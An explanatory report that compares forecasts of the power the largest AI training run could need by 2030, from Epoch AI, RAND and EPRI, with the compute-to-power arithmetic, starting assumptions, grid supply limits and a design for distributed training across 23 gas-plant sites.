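# Projections of multi-gigawatt AI training runs by 2030 and the assumptions behind them

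## What the forecasts measure and how compute becomes power

Forecasts of the electric power needed for the largest single AI training run around 2030 range from about 4 gigawatts (GW) to 100 GW. The low figure comes from extending measured trends, and the high one comes from a scenario essay. Published power figures may also describe a chip, a building, a company or the whole industry, and comparing figures that measure different things can produce a gap just as large.

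A training run is the continuous computation, lasting weeks or months, that produces one AI model. The model processes a vast body of data, and software adjusts the model's internal numbers step by step to improve its predictions. Researchers count this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), basic arithmetic steps such as a single multiplication, and call the total for one model its training compute. A frontier model is among the largest by training compute when it is released. Recent frontier models take around 10^26 FLOP. If everyone on Earth performed one such operation every second, the job would take about 400 million years, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026).

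Developers finish training runs in months by dividing the work among many chips running at once. A run's training compute is the number of chips, times the speed of each, times the length of the run. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that collects data on AI, fitted a trend to each factor for frontier models since 2018. The number of chips grew 1.69x per year, run length 1.53x and chip speed 1.41x, while training compute grew about 4.2x. The three factors multiply to only about 3.6x because the records have different gaps for each. Growth in the number of chips raises power the most. A longer run uses more energy but doesn't draw more power at any moment, and power per chip has risen by only a few percent a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*.

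One gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts (MW), roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates that this is enough to power about a million US homes. According to Ostrovsky, Seattle's demand peaks at about 1.7 GW, and the largest power plant in the United States can generate about 7 GW. A 4 GW training run would draw more than twice Seattle's peak demand. A 100 GW run would draw over three times the peak demand of New York State, which Epoch AI puts at about 31 GW.

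### Which power, and whose

Power is the rate at which energy is used, so a one-gigawatt load running for an hour uses one gigawatt-hour (GWh) of energy. Epoch AI estimates that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used about 310 GWh to train its model Grok 4. The estimate starts with 246 million chip-hours on the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Epoch AI multiplies those hours by the chip's maximum draw of 700 watts, then by 2.03 to include other computing equipment and by 1.2 to include cooling and electrical losses. It then multiplies the result by about three-quarters because hardware seldom draws its maximum power during training.

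The power a training run needs depends on its length as well as its total energy. Those 246 million chip-hours would take 102 days on 100,000 chips or 51 days on 200,000, and the shorter run would need twice the power for the same energy. Fuel use and emissions depend on total energy, but grid connections and turbines must be sized for power, so gigawatts are the unit that matters to a utility deciding whether it can serve a site.

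Peak power is the most that a run's hardware can draw at full load, including cooling and other overhead. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that Epoch AI prepared for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), uses this measure, as do the figures below unless otherwise noted. Average draw is lower. A 4 GW run averaging three-quarters of its peak would draw 3 GW and use about 7,200 GWh in 100 days, about 23 times the estimate for training Grok 4.

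IT power leaves out the building. It covers the computing equipment alone, without cooling or losses in power conversion, and it already exceeds what the chips draw. The H100 has a rating of 700 watts, but a standard server with eight of them draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip, and in a large cluster the figure reaches about 1,500, according to EPRI. For data centers built around Nvidia's later GB200 systems, Epoch AI breaks the overhead into steps:

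- a server draws 1.53 times as much as its AI chips;
- all the IT equipment together draws 1.14 times as much as the servers;
- the whole facility draws 1.4 times as much as the IT equipment.

These ratios multiply to 2.44, so the AI chips account for only about 40% of the facility's power at peak. Data center operators usually publish the last ratio as an average over the year, which for Google is 1.1. Epoch AI calculates it at maximum load, where it is higher.

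Companies often announce gigawatts without saying whether they mean IT power or the power of the whole facility. OpenAI has disclosed capacity of 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and about 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. The model described in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assigns a 90% probability to these being IT figures and 10% to their covering whole facilities. If they are IT figures, a facility-to-IT ratio of 1.3 or 1.4 would put total facility power at roughly 2.5 to 2.7 GW at the end of 2025. The documentation also converts the 1.9 GW into about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses the computing capacity of different chips as a number of H100s.

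Those figures are for a whole company, which uses much more power than any single training run. OpenAI also needs capacity for inference (the computation that answers users' requests) and research experiments. Even within research and development, the final training run took less than a quarter of compute spending at the three developers that Ostrovsky charts, including OpenAI. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had about 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, though that figure comes from a memo that its competitor OpenAI wrote for investors.

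A campus, meaning a group of data center buildings on one site, is a closer match for a run, though not an exact one. The first campuses above 1 GW were due in 2026. EPRI points out that Amazon may use its planned 2.2 GW campus for Anthropic to train one very large model, or may fill it with smaller runs and inference. A run can also span several campuses, so the power forecast for it may come through more than one grid connection. In distributed training, a developer trains one model across data centers at different sites, as Google has done with its Gemini models. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* lists a study of a 10 GW run spread over a dozen sites.

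Industry totals are much larger. Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip the major manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025 at full load would take about 30 GW. For 2030, RAND has projected up to 327 GW worldwide, a figure that ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) repeats. This is consistent with a forecast of 4 GW for one run in the same year, because several companies would be training large models at once and also serving users.

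### The identity behind most forecasts

Two further terms connect compute to power. Hardware efficiency is the number of FLOP per second that the equipment delivers for each watt it draws, and run length is the number of days a run lasts. Training compute is then the product of three quantities:

training compute = power × hardware efficiency × run length

xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, gives a sense of the sizes. EPRI puts its training compute at roughly 4×10^26 FLOP, its run length at perhaps 120 days and the peak power of its data center at about 150 MW. Dividing the first number by the other two, with the days converted to seconds, leaves about 260 billion FLOP per second for each watt. With the same hardware and a run of 240 days, xAI could have done the job on 75 MW.

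This delivered efficiency is below the chips' specifications because training runs typically achieve 30 to 40% of the hardware's theoretical speed. EPRI finds no clear trend in that share and holds it constant. Its forecast therefore attributes all efficiency gains to better chips and a switch to less precise number formats, which let a chip do more operations per second.

Forecasters mostly work with rates of change. An annual growth factor is the number by which a quantity is multiplied each year, so that 2.2x per year means it more than doubles. Rearranged and written in growth factors, the equation becomes:

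growth in power = growth in compute / (growth in run length × growth in hardware efficiency)

Epoch AI and EPRI illustrate how compute growth translates into power growth with round historical numbers. Training compute grows 4x per year, runs get 26% longer and hardware gets 40% more efficient, so power grows by 4 / (1.26 × 1.4), or about 2.27x per year. Longer runs and better hardware together reduce power relative to compute by a factor of about 1.76 each year. Epoch AI's model database supports a similar figure. Over ten years, Epoch AI attributes a 12-fold saving to hardware efficiency, an 8-fold saving to less precise number formats and a 4-fold saving to longer runs. Multiplied together, these give a 384-fold saving, or about 1.8x per year.

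The result is also close to the 2.2x annual growth in power from 2018 to 2025 that Epoch AI measured directly. But the agreement is looser than it looks, because the formula's inputs describe different groups of models. The 26% annual growth in run length is for a broad set of notable models since 2010. Among frontier models since 2018, run length grew by about 50% a year, which lowers the result to 4 / (1.5 × 1.4), or 1.9x.

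The identity is true by arithmetic, but using it to predict power assumes that each factor can change while the others stay the same, and EPRI acknowledges that this may not hold. If training runs stop getting longer, developers might build larger clusters to keep compute growing fourfold, which would make power grow faster. They might instead accept slower growth in compute, in which case power growth need not change. Similarly, a developer short of electricity could use better chips to train a bigger model and draw as much power as before. EPRI separates the factors anyway, on the grounds that compute growth has held steady through many changes in the industry. As a check, it also extends the measured power trend without splitting it into factors.

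### The starting point and five years of compounding

OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, on a cluster drawing about 22 MW. Two years later the largest known runs, for Grok 3 and Grok 4, drew about 100 to 150 MW. xAI trained both models at Colossus, its data center in Memphis, Tennessee, using at least 100,000 H100s. The power estimate for Grok 4 is less certain than the one for Grok 3, because xAI doubled Colossus to 200,000 chips and about 300 MW during 2025 and it is unclear how many chips were running when it trained Grok 4. In mid-2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5×10^26 FLOP.

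A forecaster can start from one of these runs or from a line fitted through several. Epoch AI fitted its line for EPRI to models that ranked in the top five by training compute, and adjusted it upward to approximate the largest run at each date. The line reaches about 80 MW at the start of 2025, a little over half of Grok 3's figure. The table shows five years of growth from both starting points.

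| Annual growth factor | What it corresponds to | Multiple after five years | From 80 MW | From 150 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9x | The formula with frontier models' run-length growth | 25 | 2.0 GW | 3.7 GW |
| 2.2x | Measured growth in power, 2018 to 2025 | 52 | 4.1 GW | 7.7 GW |
| 2.27x | The Epoch AI and EPRI example | 60 | 4.8 GW | 9.0 GW |
| 2.9x | Close to the formula with no growth in run length | 205 | 16 GW | 31 GW |
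| 4x | Compute growth with nothing to offset it | 1,024 | 82 GW | 154 GW |

Small differences in the yearly growth rate compound, so raising it from 2.2x to 2.9x quadruples the power projected for 2030. Applied to the 80 MW line, those two rates reproduce the range of 4 to 16 GW that Epoch AI published with EPRI. Starting from Grok 3's 150 MW instead would nearly double both ends of the range without changing any assumption about the future.

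To reach 100 GW in five years, power would have to grow about 3.7x per year from 150 MW, or 4.2x from 80 MW. The first rate is almost as fast as training compute has been growing, and the second is just as fast. Either compute would have to grow much faster than it has, or the power savings from better hardware and longer runs would have to almost disappear.

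## Forecasts extrapolated from the growth of training compute

Between August 2024 and August 2025, researchers at Epoch AI and at RAND, a US policy research organization, published three forecasts that extrapolate past growth in training compute to 2030. Forecasters usually convert growth in compute into growth in power, then apply that growth to the power draw of a recent run. The three forecasts are 6 GW, 8 GW and a range of 4 to 16 GW. All three depend on compute continuing to grow at about its past rate, roughly fourfold a year. The forecasters differ in how much longer they expect runs to become, the size of the run they start from and the point in 2030 to which they extrapolate.

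### Llama 3.1, scaled up 5,000 times

Epoch AI published the earliest of these forecasts, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, in August 2024. It started from Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta had trained on 16,000 H100s and released a month earlier. Each H100 is rated at 700 watts, but Epoch AI allowed 1,700 watts per chip to cover other processors, networking, cooling and power distribution. The total was 27 MW for a training run of about 4×10^25 FLOP.

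With compute growing about 4x per year, the largest run in 2030 would take 2×10^29 FLOP, or 5,000 times as much as Llama. If power rose in step, it would reach about 136 GW. Epoch AI expected three savings to bring that down:

- Better chips would save a factor of 4. The peak speed per watt of chips used for AI training rose about 1.28x per year between 2010 and 2024, and Epoch AI extended that rate to the end of the decade.
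- 8-bit arithmetic would save a factor of 2. Meta trained Llama with numbers stored in 16 binary digits. An H100 does about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers, and the startup Inflection AI had already trained a model that way.
- Longer runs would save a factor of 3. Run length had grown about 20% a year among notable models since 2010. Meta's run took 72 days, so tripling it means about 216 days. Epoch AI thought runs of more than a year unlikely, because developers would want to start again with better algorithms.

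The savings multiply to a factor of 24. Dividing 5,000 by 24 gives about 208, which Epoch AI rounded to 200, and 208 times 27 MW is 5.6 GW. Epoch AI gave the result as 6 GW. Large aluminum smelters, which are among the most power-intensive industrial sites, draw about 1 GW at most.

The result changes in proportion to each of these factors. It would be 11 GW if developers kept to 16-bit arithmetic, 17 GW if runs stayed at 72 days, and 34 GW if both were true. The estimate could also be too high. If chips improved by 40% a year, the rate in Epoch AI's later data for nine widely used AI chips, they would cut the power needed by a factor of about 7.5 over six years, and the run would need only 3 GW.

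Llama was also a low starting point. Epoch AI's multiples work out to annual growth of 4.1x in compute and 2.4x in power over six years. At that rate, the largest run would have drawn about 45 MW in February 2025. Training Grok 3, which xAI released that month, drew more than twice that much power and used about ten times Llama's compute. Epoch AI has since lowered its estimate for the Llama run to 22 MW in its model data, which would reduce the 2030 figure to 4.6 GW if everything else stayed the same.

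### One run at 8 GW, the industry at 327 GW

*AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth*, published at RAND by Pilz, Mahmood and Heim in January 2025, projects that individual training runs could need up to 1 GW in a single location by 2028 and 8 GW by 2030, if "current training compute scaling trends persist". Pilz and colleagues add that decentralized training could spread this demand over several locations. A single campus would therefore have to supply the full 8 GW only if the developer kept the run in one place. TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025* reprints the key findings.

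The key findings give the condition and the results but not the growth factors that connect them. The results rise eightfold in two years, which implies growth of 2.8x per year. The formula gives almost exactly that rate (4 / 1.4 = 2.86) if each year compute grows fourfold, hardware becomes 40% more efficient and run length stays the same. Other combinations would fit too, and the implied rate is imprecise because the published figures are round numbers. If the 1 GW figure were rounded down from 1.3 GW, for example, growth would be only 2.5x per year.

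If power grew 2.8x per year to reach 1 GW at the start of 2028, it would have been about 44 MW at the start of 2025. That is between the training power of Llama (27 MW) and that of Grok 3, which xAI released three weeks after the RAND report came out. The 8 GW forecast therefore seems to reflect fast growth from a fairly low start, though the starting figure is reconstructed from two rounded numbers.

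RAND's projections of 68 GW in 2027 and 327 GW in 2030 cover all AI data centers worldwide, including those that answer users' requests. Pilz and colleagues based these projections on the supply of AI chips. According to EPRI, they estimated capacity at 10.7 GW at the start of 2025 and assumed 70% annual growth, the middle case in Epoch AI's 2024 estimates of how fast chip production could expand.

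A short calculation comes close to both totals. RAND expected about 10 GW of new capacity in 2025. If annual additions then grow by 70% a year, total capacity reaches 67 GW at the end of 2027 and 341 GW at the end of 2030. Total capacity grows faster than 70% a year at first because one year's new chips need almost as much power as all the chips installed before them. EPRI instead applied the 70% growth rate to total capacity, starting from 10 GW and compounding for five years, and got 140 GW. The same growth rate can therefore yield 140 GW or more than 300 GW for "2030", depending on whether it applies to new chips or all chips, and whether the total is for the start or the end of the year.

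So far the industry is ahead of RAND's projection. RAND's 10.7 GW plus 10 GW of additions comes to about 21 GW at the end of 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that the actual figure was about 30 GW.

RAND's projected 8 GW training run would use about 2.4% of the 327 GW it projects for the industry. The first forecast is based on the trend in training compute and the second on the trend in chip supply, so one could be wrong even if the other is right. If chip supply grew more slowly than projected and the industry reached only 140 GW, an 8 GW run would still fit within that total, at about 6% of it. Faster industry growth, like that in 2025, would not necessarily make the largest run bigger, because the extra chips might go to serving users.

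### A range in place of a single number

In its August 2025 white paper for EPRI, Epoch AI used the same formula as before but gave each input a range.

| Input | Annual growth, low | Annual growth, high | Where the range comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.6x | 4.9x | 90% confidence interval around a measured rate of 4.2x |
| Hardware efficiency | 1.33x | 1.52x | Low: the average of two measured trends, 26% and 40% a year. High: the same, plus a doubling over five years from 8-bit arithmetic |
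| Run length | 1.10x | 1.20x | A judgment that past growth of 26 to 50% a year cannot last |

The range for compute is statistical and reflects how precisely the past growth rate can be estimated from past models. EPRI describes the efficiency figures as two plausible scenarios, not as upper and lower bounds. The run-length figures are also reference scenarios, in which runs lengthen from 100 days in 2025 to about 160 to 250 days in 2030.

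Epoch AI used a Monte Carlo simulation to combine the ranges. The simulation repeatedly picked random growth rates for compute, efficiency and run length, then calculated the resulting growth in power. Values near the middle of each range came up most often. The median result was 2.6x per year, with a tenth of the results below 2.2x and a tenth above 2.9x.

Dividing the midpoint for compute growth (about 4.2x) by those for efficiency (about 1.42x) and run length (about 1.15x) reproduces the median, 2.57x per year. Random sampling affects the width of the range more than the median. Combining the values least favorable to growth gives 2.0x per year, and combining the most favorable gives 3.3x. Over five years from the same starting power, those rates would lead to between 2.4 and 34 GW. The published range is much narrower because independent random draws seldom land at three extremes at once.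 Compute growth accounts for most of the remaining width because its high value is 36% above its low one, compared with 14% for efficiency and 9% for run length.

Epoch AI needed a starting value to convert growth rates into gigawatts, and the white paper contains more than one. The main text describes a baseline of around 100 MW in early 2025, which would grow to between 5 and 21 GW by the start of 2030 at 2.2x to 2.9x a year. The published range of 4 to 16 GW follows only from the lower value in Appendix C, about 80 MW.

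The 80 MW starting value comes from Epoch AI's fitted line. To represent the largest runs, Epoch AI measured how widely individual models scatter around the line and moved it up by 0.84 standard deviations, to about the 80th percentile. Three years of growth from 80 MW give 0.85 to 1.95 GW, which the white paper rounds to 1 to 2 GW by 2028. Five years give 4.1 to 16.4 GW by 2030. The median growth rate gives 1.4 GW in 2028 and 9.5 GW in 2030. The white paper's headline phrase, "exceeding 4 GW," corresponds to the bottom of the 2030 range.

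### The historic baseline

EPRI's chart also has a lower line, called the historic baseline, which continues the measured 2.2x annual growth in power and reaches 4 GW in 2030. This matches the bottom of the simulated range, which Epoch AI derived by a different method. The baseline assumes only that whatever has driven developers to build larger clusters will keep doing so at the same pace, so it needs no assumptions about compute, chips or run length.

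Epoch AI's measured growth rate for models in the top five by compute is based on 29 models and has a 90% confidence interval of 1.9x to 2.4x a year. Starting from 80 MW, that interval gives a range of 2.0 to 6.4 GW, compared with the single figure of 4 GW. EPRI draws the baseline as a line without an uncertainty band, so it looks more exact on the chart than it is.

EPRI checks the baseline against records of AI supercomputers, the large clusters on which developers train their models. The power capacity of the leading machines grew 1.95x per year. Dividing the 2.5x annual growth in their computing power by a 1.33x annual gain in efficiency gives a second estimate of 1.88x. Both rates are below 2.2x, and starting from 80 MW, they would give only about 2 GW in 2030. However, some of the machines served mainly scientific research, so they are an imperfect guide to what AI companies build.

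Starting from the power of a whole cluster, rather than a single training run, also changes the result. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), whose lead author, Pilz, also led the RAND report, estimates that the power of the leading machines grew 2.0x per year. The record rose from 13 MW for Summit, a US government research machine, in January 2019 to about 300 MW for xAI's Colossus in March 2025. If it kept doubling every year, it would reach 9.6 GW in March 2030, more than twice EPRI's baseline despite the slower growth. The starting value is higher partly because it covers all of Colossus after its expansion, and xAI may not have used all of it for one run.

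### Longer runs or bigger clusters

The simulation draws each growth rate independently, which EPRI identifies as the model's main weakness. This matters most for run length, because developers can respond to a limit on run length by using larger clusters or by growing compute more slowly.

Run length for frontier models has been growing about 1.5x per year and their power 2.2x. If growth in run length slows to 1.15x, the middle of EPRI's range, developers would have to expand their clusters faster to keep compute growing at 4.2x per year. Power growth would rise to about 2.9x per year, taking power from 80 MW to 16 GW in 2030. If developers kept expanding clusters at the old pace, power would reach only 4 GW and compute would grow about 3.2x per year, leaving the largest model of 2030 with roughly a quarter of the compute it would otherwise have had. Forecasts can therefore differ by the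 entire published range depending on whether they assume more power or less compute.

EPRI considers the higher growth rates for power less likely to be achievable, and calls it debatable whether compute would keep growing 4x per year if run length grew by only 10%. Epoch AI's summary of the paper gives developers' response to limits on run length as the main reason power might grow faster than it has. The median of 2.6x therefore rests on the assumption that developers will make up for at least some of the lost time with larger clusters.

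Developers could likewise use efficiency gains, including those from 8-bit arithmetic, to train larger models instead of saving power. EPRI argues that this effect is limited in the short run because larger training runs also need more data and preliminary experiments, which take time to prepare even when better chips arrive suddenly. EPRI suggests that this may help explain why compute has grown steadily, but does not test the explanation.

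### How far into 2030

At these growth rates, a few months make a large difference to a forecast. Epoch AI's 2024 calculation covers about six years of growth from mid-2024, so its 6 GW figure is for mid-2030. The range of 4 to 16 GW covers the five years from the start of 2025 to the start of 2030, and another year at the same rates would raise it to 9 to 48 GW. RAND's industry totals fit best with the end of 2030, and its 8 GW figure may be for the same date.

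The table compares the forecasts. The annual rates for Epoch AI's 2024 study and the entries for RAND are calculated from the published results.

| Forecast | Starting power | Compute growth | Efficiency growth | Run-length growth | Power growth | Largest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 27 MW, mid-2024 | 4.1x | 1.41x | 1.20x | 2.4x | 6 GW, mid-2030 |
| RAND, 2025 | About 44 MW, early 2025 | Current trend | Not stated | Not stated | 2.8x | 8 GW, 2030 |
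| Epoch AI and EPRI, median | 80 MW, early 2025 | 4.2x | 1.42x | 1.15x | 2.6x | 9.5 GW, early 2030 |
| Epoch AI and EPRI, historic baseline | 80 MW, early 2025 | Not used | Not used | Not used | 2.2x | 4 GW, early 2030 |

Epoch AI changed its assumptions about compute and efficiency very little between 2024 and 2025. EPRI's 2025 median forecast is higher than the 2024 forecast mainly because it starts from a higher power draw. In the 2024 forecast, the largest run would have drawn about 40 MW at the start of 2025, half the 80 MW in EPRI's. Extended to the middle of 2030, EPRI's median would reach about 15 GW, roughly two and a half times the 2024 figure for the same date.

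The dates also lag behind the demand for electricity. Epoch AI dates a training run by the model's release, because developers rarely disclose when a run began. Grok 3 came out in February 2025, but its training finished in early January after perhaps 120 days, so the cluster was drawing power in the autumn of 2024. A model released at the start of 2030 would similarly need its power during 2029.

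Epoch AI had published several more studies of AI and energy by September 2026, but its list of energy research included no new version of the 4 to 16 GW forecast. The closest to an update is in the July 2026 overview, where Ostrovsky writes that frontier training could reach 10 GW by the end of the decade if trends continue. Ostrovsky doesn't show a calculation, but doubling every year from 150 MW in early 2025 gives 9.6 GW in early 2031, and EPRI's historic baseline reaches 9 GW at about the same time. The same doubling gives 4.8 GW in early 2030, so the new figure is compatible with the low end of the old range if it refers to one year later.

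Epoch AI has since lowered some of its power estimates for past runs. It now puts GPT-4 at 19 MW, down from 22 MW in the white paper, and Grok 3 at 110 MW, down from about 150 MW. Starting from the new Grok 3 figure, growth of 2.2x to 2.9x a year would give 5.7 to 23 GW at the start of 2030. This narrows but does not close the gap between forecasts that start from the largest known run and those that start from EPRI's fitted line.

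### What a trend line leaves out

A steady growth rate averages over uneven growth. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-3 drew 4.8 MW in 2020, and no frontier model drew more until GPT-4 came out almost three years later. Llama 3.1 405B raised the record only from 19 to 22 MW, but seven months later Grok 3 raised it fivefold. Even if the long-run rate holds until 2030, the largest run that year could be well above or below the trend line.

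The same data allow a rough test of the method. Someone who started from GPT-3 in May 2020 and applied 2.2x per year would have projected about 44 MW for March 2023, more than twice what GPT-4 drew, and about 200 MW for February 2025, when Grok 3 drew 110 MW by the current estimate. An error of less than a factor of two is respectable over almost five years in which the record rose 23-fold. But the test favors the method, because Epoch AI measured the 2.2x rate from data that include these models, and nobody had that rate in 2020. An error of the same size in 2030 would be the difference between 4 GW and more than 7 GW. GPT-3 also drew far more power than other models at the time, so a projection from it ran too high for years, and a projection from Grok 3 might do the same.

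EPRI's range of 4 to 16 GW for the largest training run in 2030 reflects uncertainty about growth rates but not about the starting value. The interval for compute growth comes from past data and shows how well a constant rate fits them. It doesn't account for the possibility that developers run short of money or data, or that larger models stop repaying their cost. EPRI acknowledges this and calls the extension of current compute growth to 2030 a simplification. The range is therefore easy to misread as an 80% chance that the largest run's power demand will fall within it.

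Growth must slow at some point, because power that doubles each year rises a thousandfold in a decade. EPRI considers that clearly unsustainable and expects compute growth to slow "almost certainly by the 2030s". A line fitted to years of steady growth gives no indication of when the slowdown will begin. If it began in 2028, the forecasts for that year could be correct while those for 2030 were several times too high.

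The growth of the industry also limits how large a single run can become. EPRI estimates that all AI data centers had a capacity of about 10 GW in 2025, so a run of 80 MW used less than 1% of it. One EPRI projection, based on the recent growth in installed computing, puts the total at 120 GW in 2030. The median run of 9.5 GW would then use about 8% of capacity and the high-end run 14%. After five more years at the same rates, the median run would use about 80% of the world's AI capacity. Several companies train large models and all of them need chips to serve their users, so long before that point the industry would have to expand faster or the largest run would have to grow more slowly.

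None of these calculations accounts for limits on electricity supply. A 16 GW run would need more than 1% of US generating capacity (about 1,300 GW) and more than twice the capacity of the country's largest power plant. EPRI says that it did not model supply limits in detail, and that it is unclear whether a 10 GW run will be feasible by 2030, even if spread over several regions.

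## How much power one training run could obtain

Extending a trend to 2030 gives the power that developers would want, which may exceed the available supply. Epoch AI's 2024 study, the source of the 6 GW demand figure, also estimated that one run could obtain 2 to 5 GW on a single US campus and 2 to 45 GW across many sites. RAND has since estimated how much generating capacity the United States will add by 2030 and assessed sites that could host it.

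### One campus and one local grid

Epoch AI based its campus range on contracts, reported plans and the opinions of utility executives, not on a model of the grid. The low end was Amazon's campus in Pennsylvania, which had a contract for up to 960 MW from the nuclear plant next door. Two utilities were trying to hold Amazon to 300 MW, arguing that the arrangement avoided the shared costs of the grid. The high end was Stargate, a campus reportedly planned by Microsoft and OpenAI, which might need 5 GW by 2030. The chief executive of NextEra, the largest US utility, had said that sites for 1 GW existed but that 5 GW would be hard to place.

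According to S&P Global, EPRI's 2025 white paper noted that the 5 GW project may have been canceled. The Stargate campus that the paper still included was a 1.2 GW site in Abilene, Texas.

A developer could avoid the grid by building beside a large power plant, but few plants are large enough. Epoch AI counted 27 in the United States above 2.5 GW, and much of their output is probably committed under long-term contracts. It found only two plants above 3 GW built since 2000, one of which took about five years to build. It therefore thought it unlikely that any existing or planned plant could supply more than 3 GW to an on-site data center by 2030.

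Larger campuses would have to draw on the local grid, and Epoch AI based its estimate of that limit on Northern Virginia, the largest data center hub in the country. Nearly 300 data centers there had connections totaling about 5 GW. Growth of 10% a year would bring the total to about 9 GW in 2030, which Epoch AI rounded to 10. It judged that a run on one local network was unlikely to exceed this, since the run would need as much power as every data center in the region combined. Because the estimate is based on an existing hub, it doesn't rule out a larger supply built for the purpose. The US Department of Energy's *Powering America's AI Future* describes such a plan, a partnership with SoftBank and the utility AEP Ohio to build 10 GW of new generation at Portsmouth, Ohio.

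If a campus can't get more power, a training run there can still use more compute by lasting longer. Epoch AI calculated that 5 GW would be enough for the 2×10^29 FLOP run it expected in 2030, if the run lasted over 300 days.

### Thirty gigawatts, a third and four-fifths

For distributed training, Epoch AI estimated how much US data center capacity one company could gather for one run. It started from about 40 GW in 2024, which would grow to about 90 GW in 2030 at 15% a year. Ordinary data centers, growing 8% a year from 37 GW, would take about 60 GW of that, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the largest company held 33% of the AI capacity and put 80% of its share into one run, the run would get about 8 GW.

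The 30 GW is the difference between two large numbers, so a small change in either has a large effect on it. AI would have only 11 GW and the largest run 3 GW if total capacity grew by 10% a year, but 59 GW and 16 GW if it grew by 20%. Epoch AI considered annual growth of 10 to 30% achievable. It also noted that cloud companies might give AI some of the capacity meant for ordinary computing if AI paid better.

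Later forecasts suggest that 30 GW was too low. In its 2025 white paper, EPRI expected more than 50 GW of AI capacity in the United States by 2030, according to S&P Global, which would raise the largest run to 13 GW. The research firm BNEF expects about 118 GW of US data center demand in 2030 (Walton, 2026, *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW by 2033*). Subtracting the same 60 GW for ordinary computing leaves 58 GW for AI and 15 GW for the largest run, if BNEF's demand figure is comparable with Epoch AI's capacity figure.

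Epoch AI based the 33% on Google's share of AI chips rather than electricity, and chose Google because its share was the largest. It estimated that at the start of 2024 Google had between 400,000 and 1.4 million H100-equivalents out of a total of 1.5 to 3.5 million. The true share could be anywhere from 20% to 50%, partly because little is public about how many of its own chips Google makes. A developer that rents its computing may have a much smaller share. At the end of 2025 OpenAI had about 2.6 GW of the world's 30 GW of AI capacity, or 9%, though its share of US capacity would be higher. With a 10% share of 30 GW, a developer could use 2.4 GW for one run.

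The 80% share is the weakest of the three inputs. Epoch AI assumed that a lab uses as much computing to serve a model as it used to train it, and that training compute grows fourfold each year. In 2030, four units of computing would then go to training for every unit that serves the 2029 model, or 80% of the total. But those four units would have to cover experiments and smaller models as well as the largest run. Ostrovsky found that final training runs accounted for less than a quarter of research compute spending at three developers. That figure covers spending over time, while the 80% is a share at one moment, so the two don't necessarily conflict. A company that gave 80% of its chips to one run for 100 days would use 22% of its computing for the year, but it would have to clear most other work off those chips during the run. At a 40% share, the estimate falls from 8 GW to 4 GW.

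Epoch AI combined ranges for these inputs into an 80% interval of 2 to 45 GW for the power one training run could obtain. It estimated that one run could use 16 to 40% of AI capacity. Even at 40%, a 45 GW run would need about 112 GW of AI capacity in the United States, nearly four times the central estimate of that capacity.

Epoch AI called the estimate conservative because it assumed that nobody would build power plants faster than utilities and analysts already expected. Money wouldn't prevent faster construction, because a gas plant costs $900 to $2,500 per kilowatt, depending on whether it captures its carbon, while an H100 costs about $17,000 per kilowatt of power it needs. Long lead times are a bigger obstacle. Transmission lines take about ten years to complete, new power plants have recently waited about five years for a grid connection, and transformers can take two years to arrive.

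### A 10 GW run at 23 power plants

The 8 GW estimate assumes that widely separated data centers can train one model together. In October 2025, Jaime Sevilla and Anton Troynikov tested that assumption with a worked design in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*. They chose 23 gas plants between Illinois, Pennsylvania and Georgia, each with roughly 300 to 800 MW to spare, and imagined a data center beside each one. A 4,800 km ring of fiber-optic cable would connect the sites. Together they could power about 3.7 million of Nvidia's GB200-generation chips, enough to do 5×10^28 FLOP in 100 days, which is 100 times the training compute of Grok 4.

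Every site would hold a complete copy of the model. At each training step, the developer divides a batch of data among the sites in proportion to their computing capacity. Each site uses its part to compute a gradient, the direction in which to adjust the model's internal numbers. The sites then pass their gradients around the ring in both directions, adding them up as they go, until all 23 have the same total. They apply the same adjustment to their copies and start on the next batch. This method, called data parallelism, sends much less data between sites than splitting the model would. According to Epoch AI, Google used it to train Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested a similar approach between two data centers 1,000 km apart.

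Chips may sit idle while the gradients travel, so the exchange has to be short compared with the computation. Epoch AI considered a hypothetical model with 72 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and batches of 1.1 billion tokens (short pieces of text). A 100-day run would have about 1.8 million steps of 4.8 seconds each. Epoch AI allowed a quarter of a second for each exchange, which would lengthen training by only 5% even if all computation stopped during the exchange.

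Signal travel takes up little of that time, since light in fiber takes 5 microseconds per kilometer, or 24 milliseconds for the whole ring. The volume of data is the larger problem. At 16 bits per parameter, each link must carry about 1.15 petabits (1.15×10^15 bits) in each direction at every step. A connection of 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of the large transatlantic cable MAREA, would do this in about 190 milliseconds, bringing the total to roughly 220 milliseconds.

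The result depends heavily on batch size. Larger batches leave more time between exchanges, but beyond a certain size they stop improving the gradient much. Epoch AI estimated its batch size of 1.1 billion tokens by extrapolating published research to a far larger dataset than anyone has used. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with batches of at most 63 million tokens. With batches that small, each step of the 10 GW run would take about 0.27 seconds, and the same exchange could make training take 80% longer. More bandwidth would shorten the exchange, but the data would still take 24 milliseconds to travel, adding about 9% to the training time. Developers can, however, reduce the delay by sending part of the gradient before the rest is ready, and much of a real run would go into generating data and reinforcement learning, which are easier to divide.

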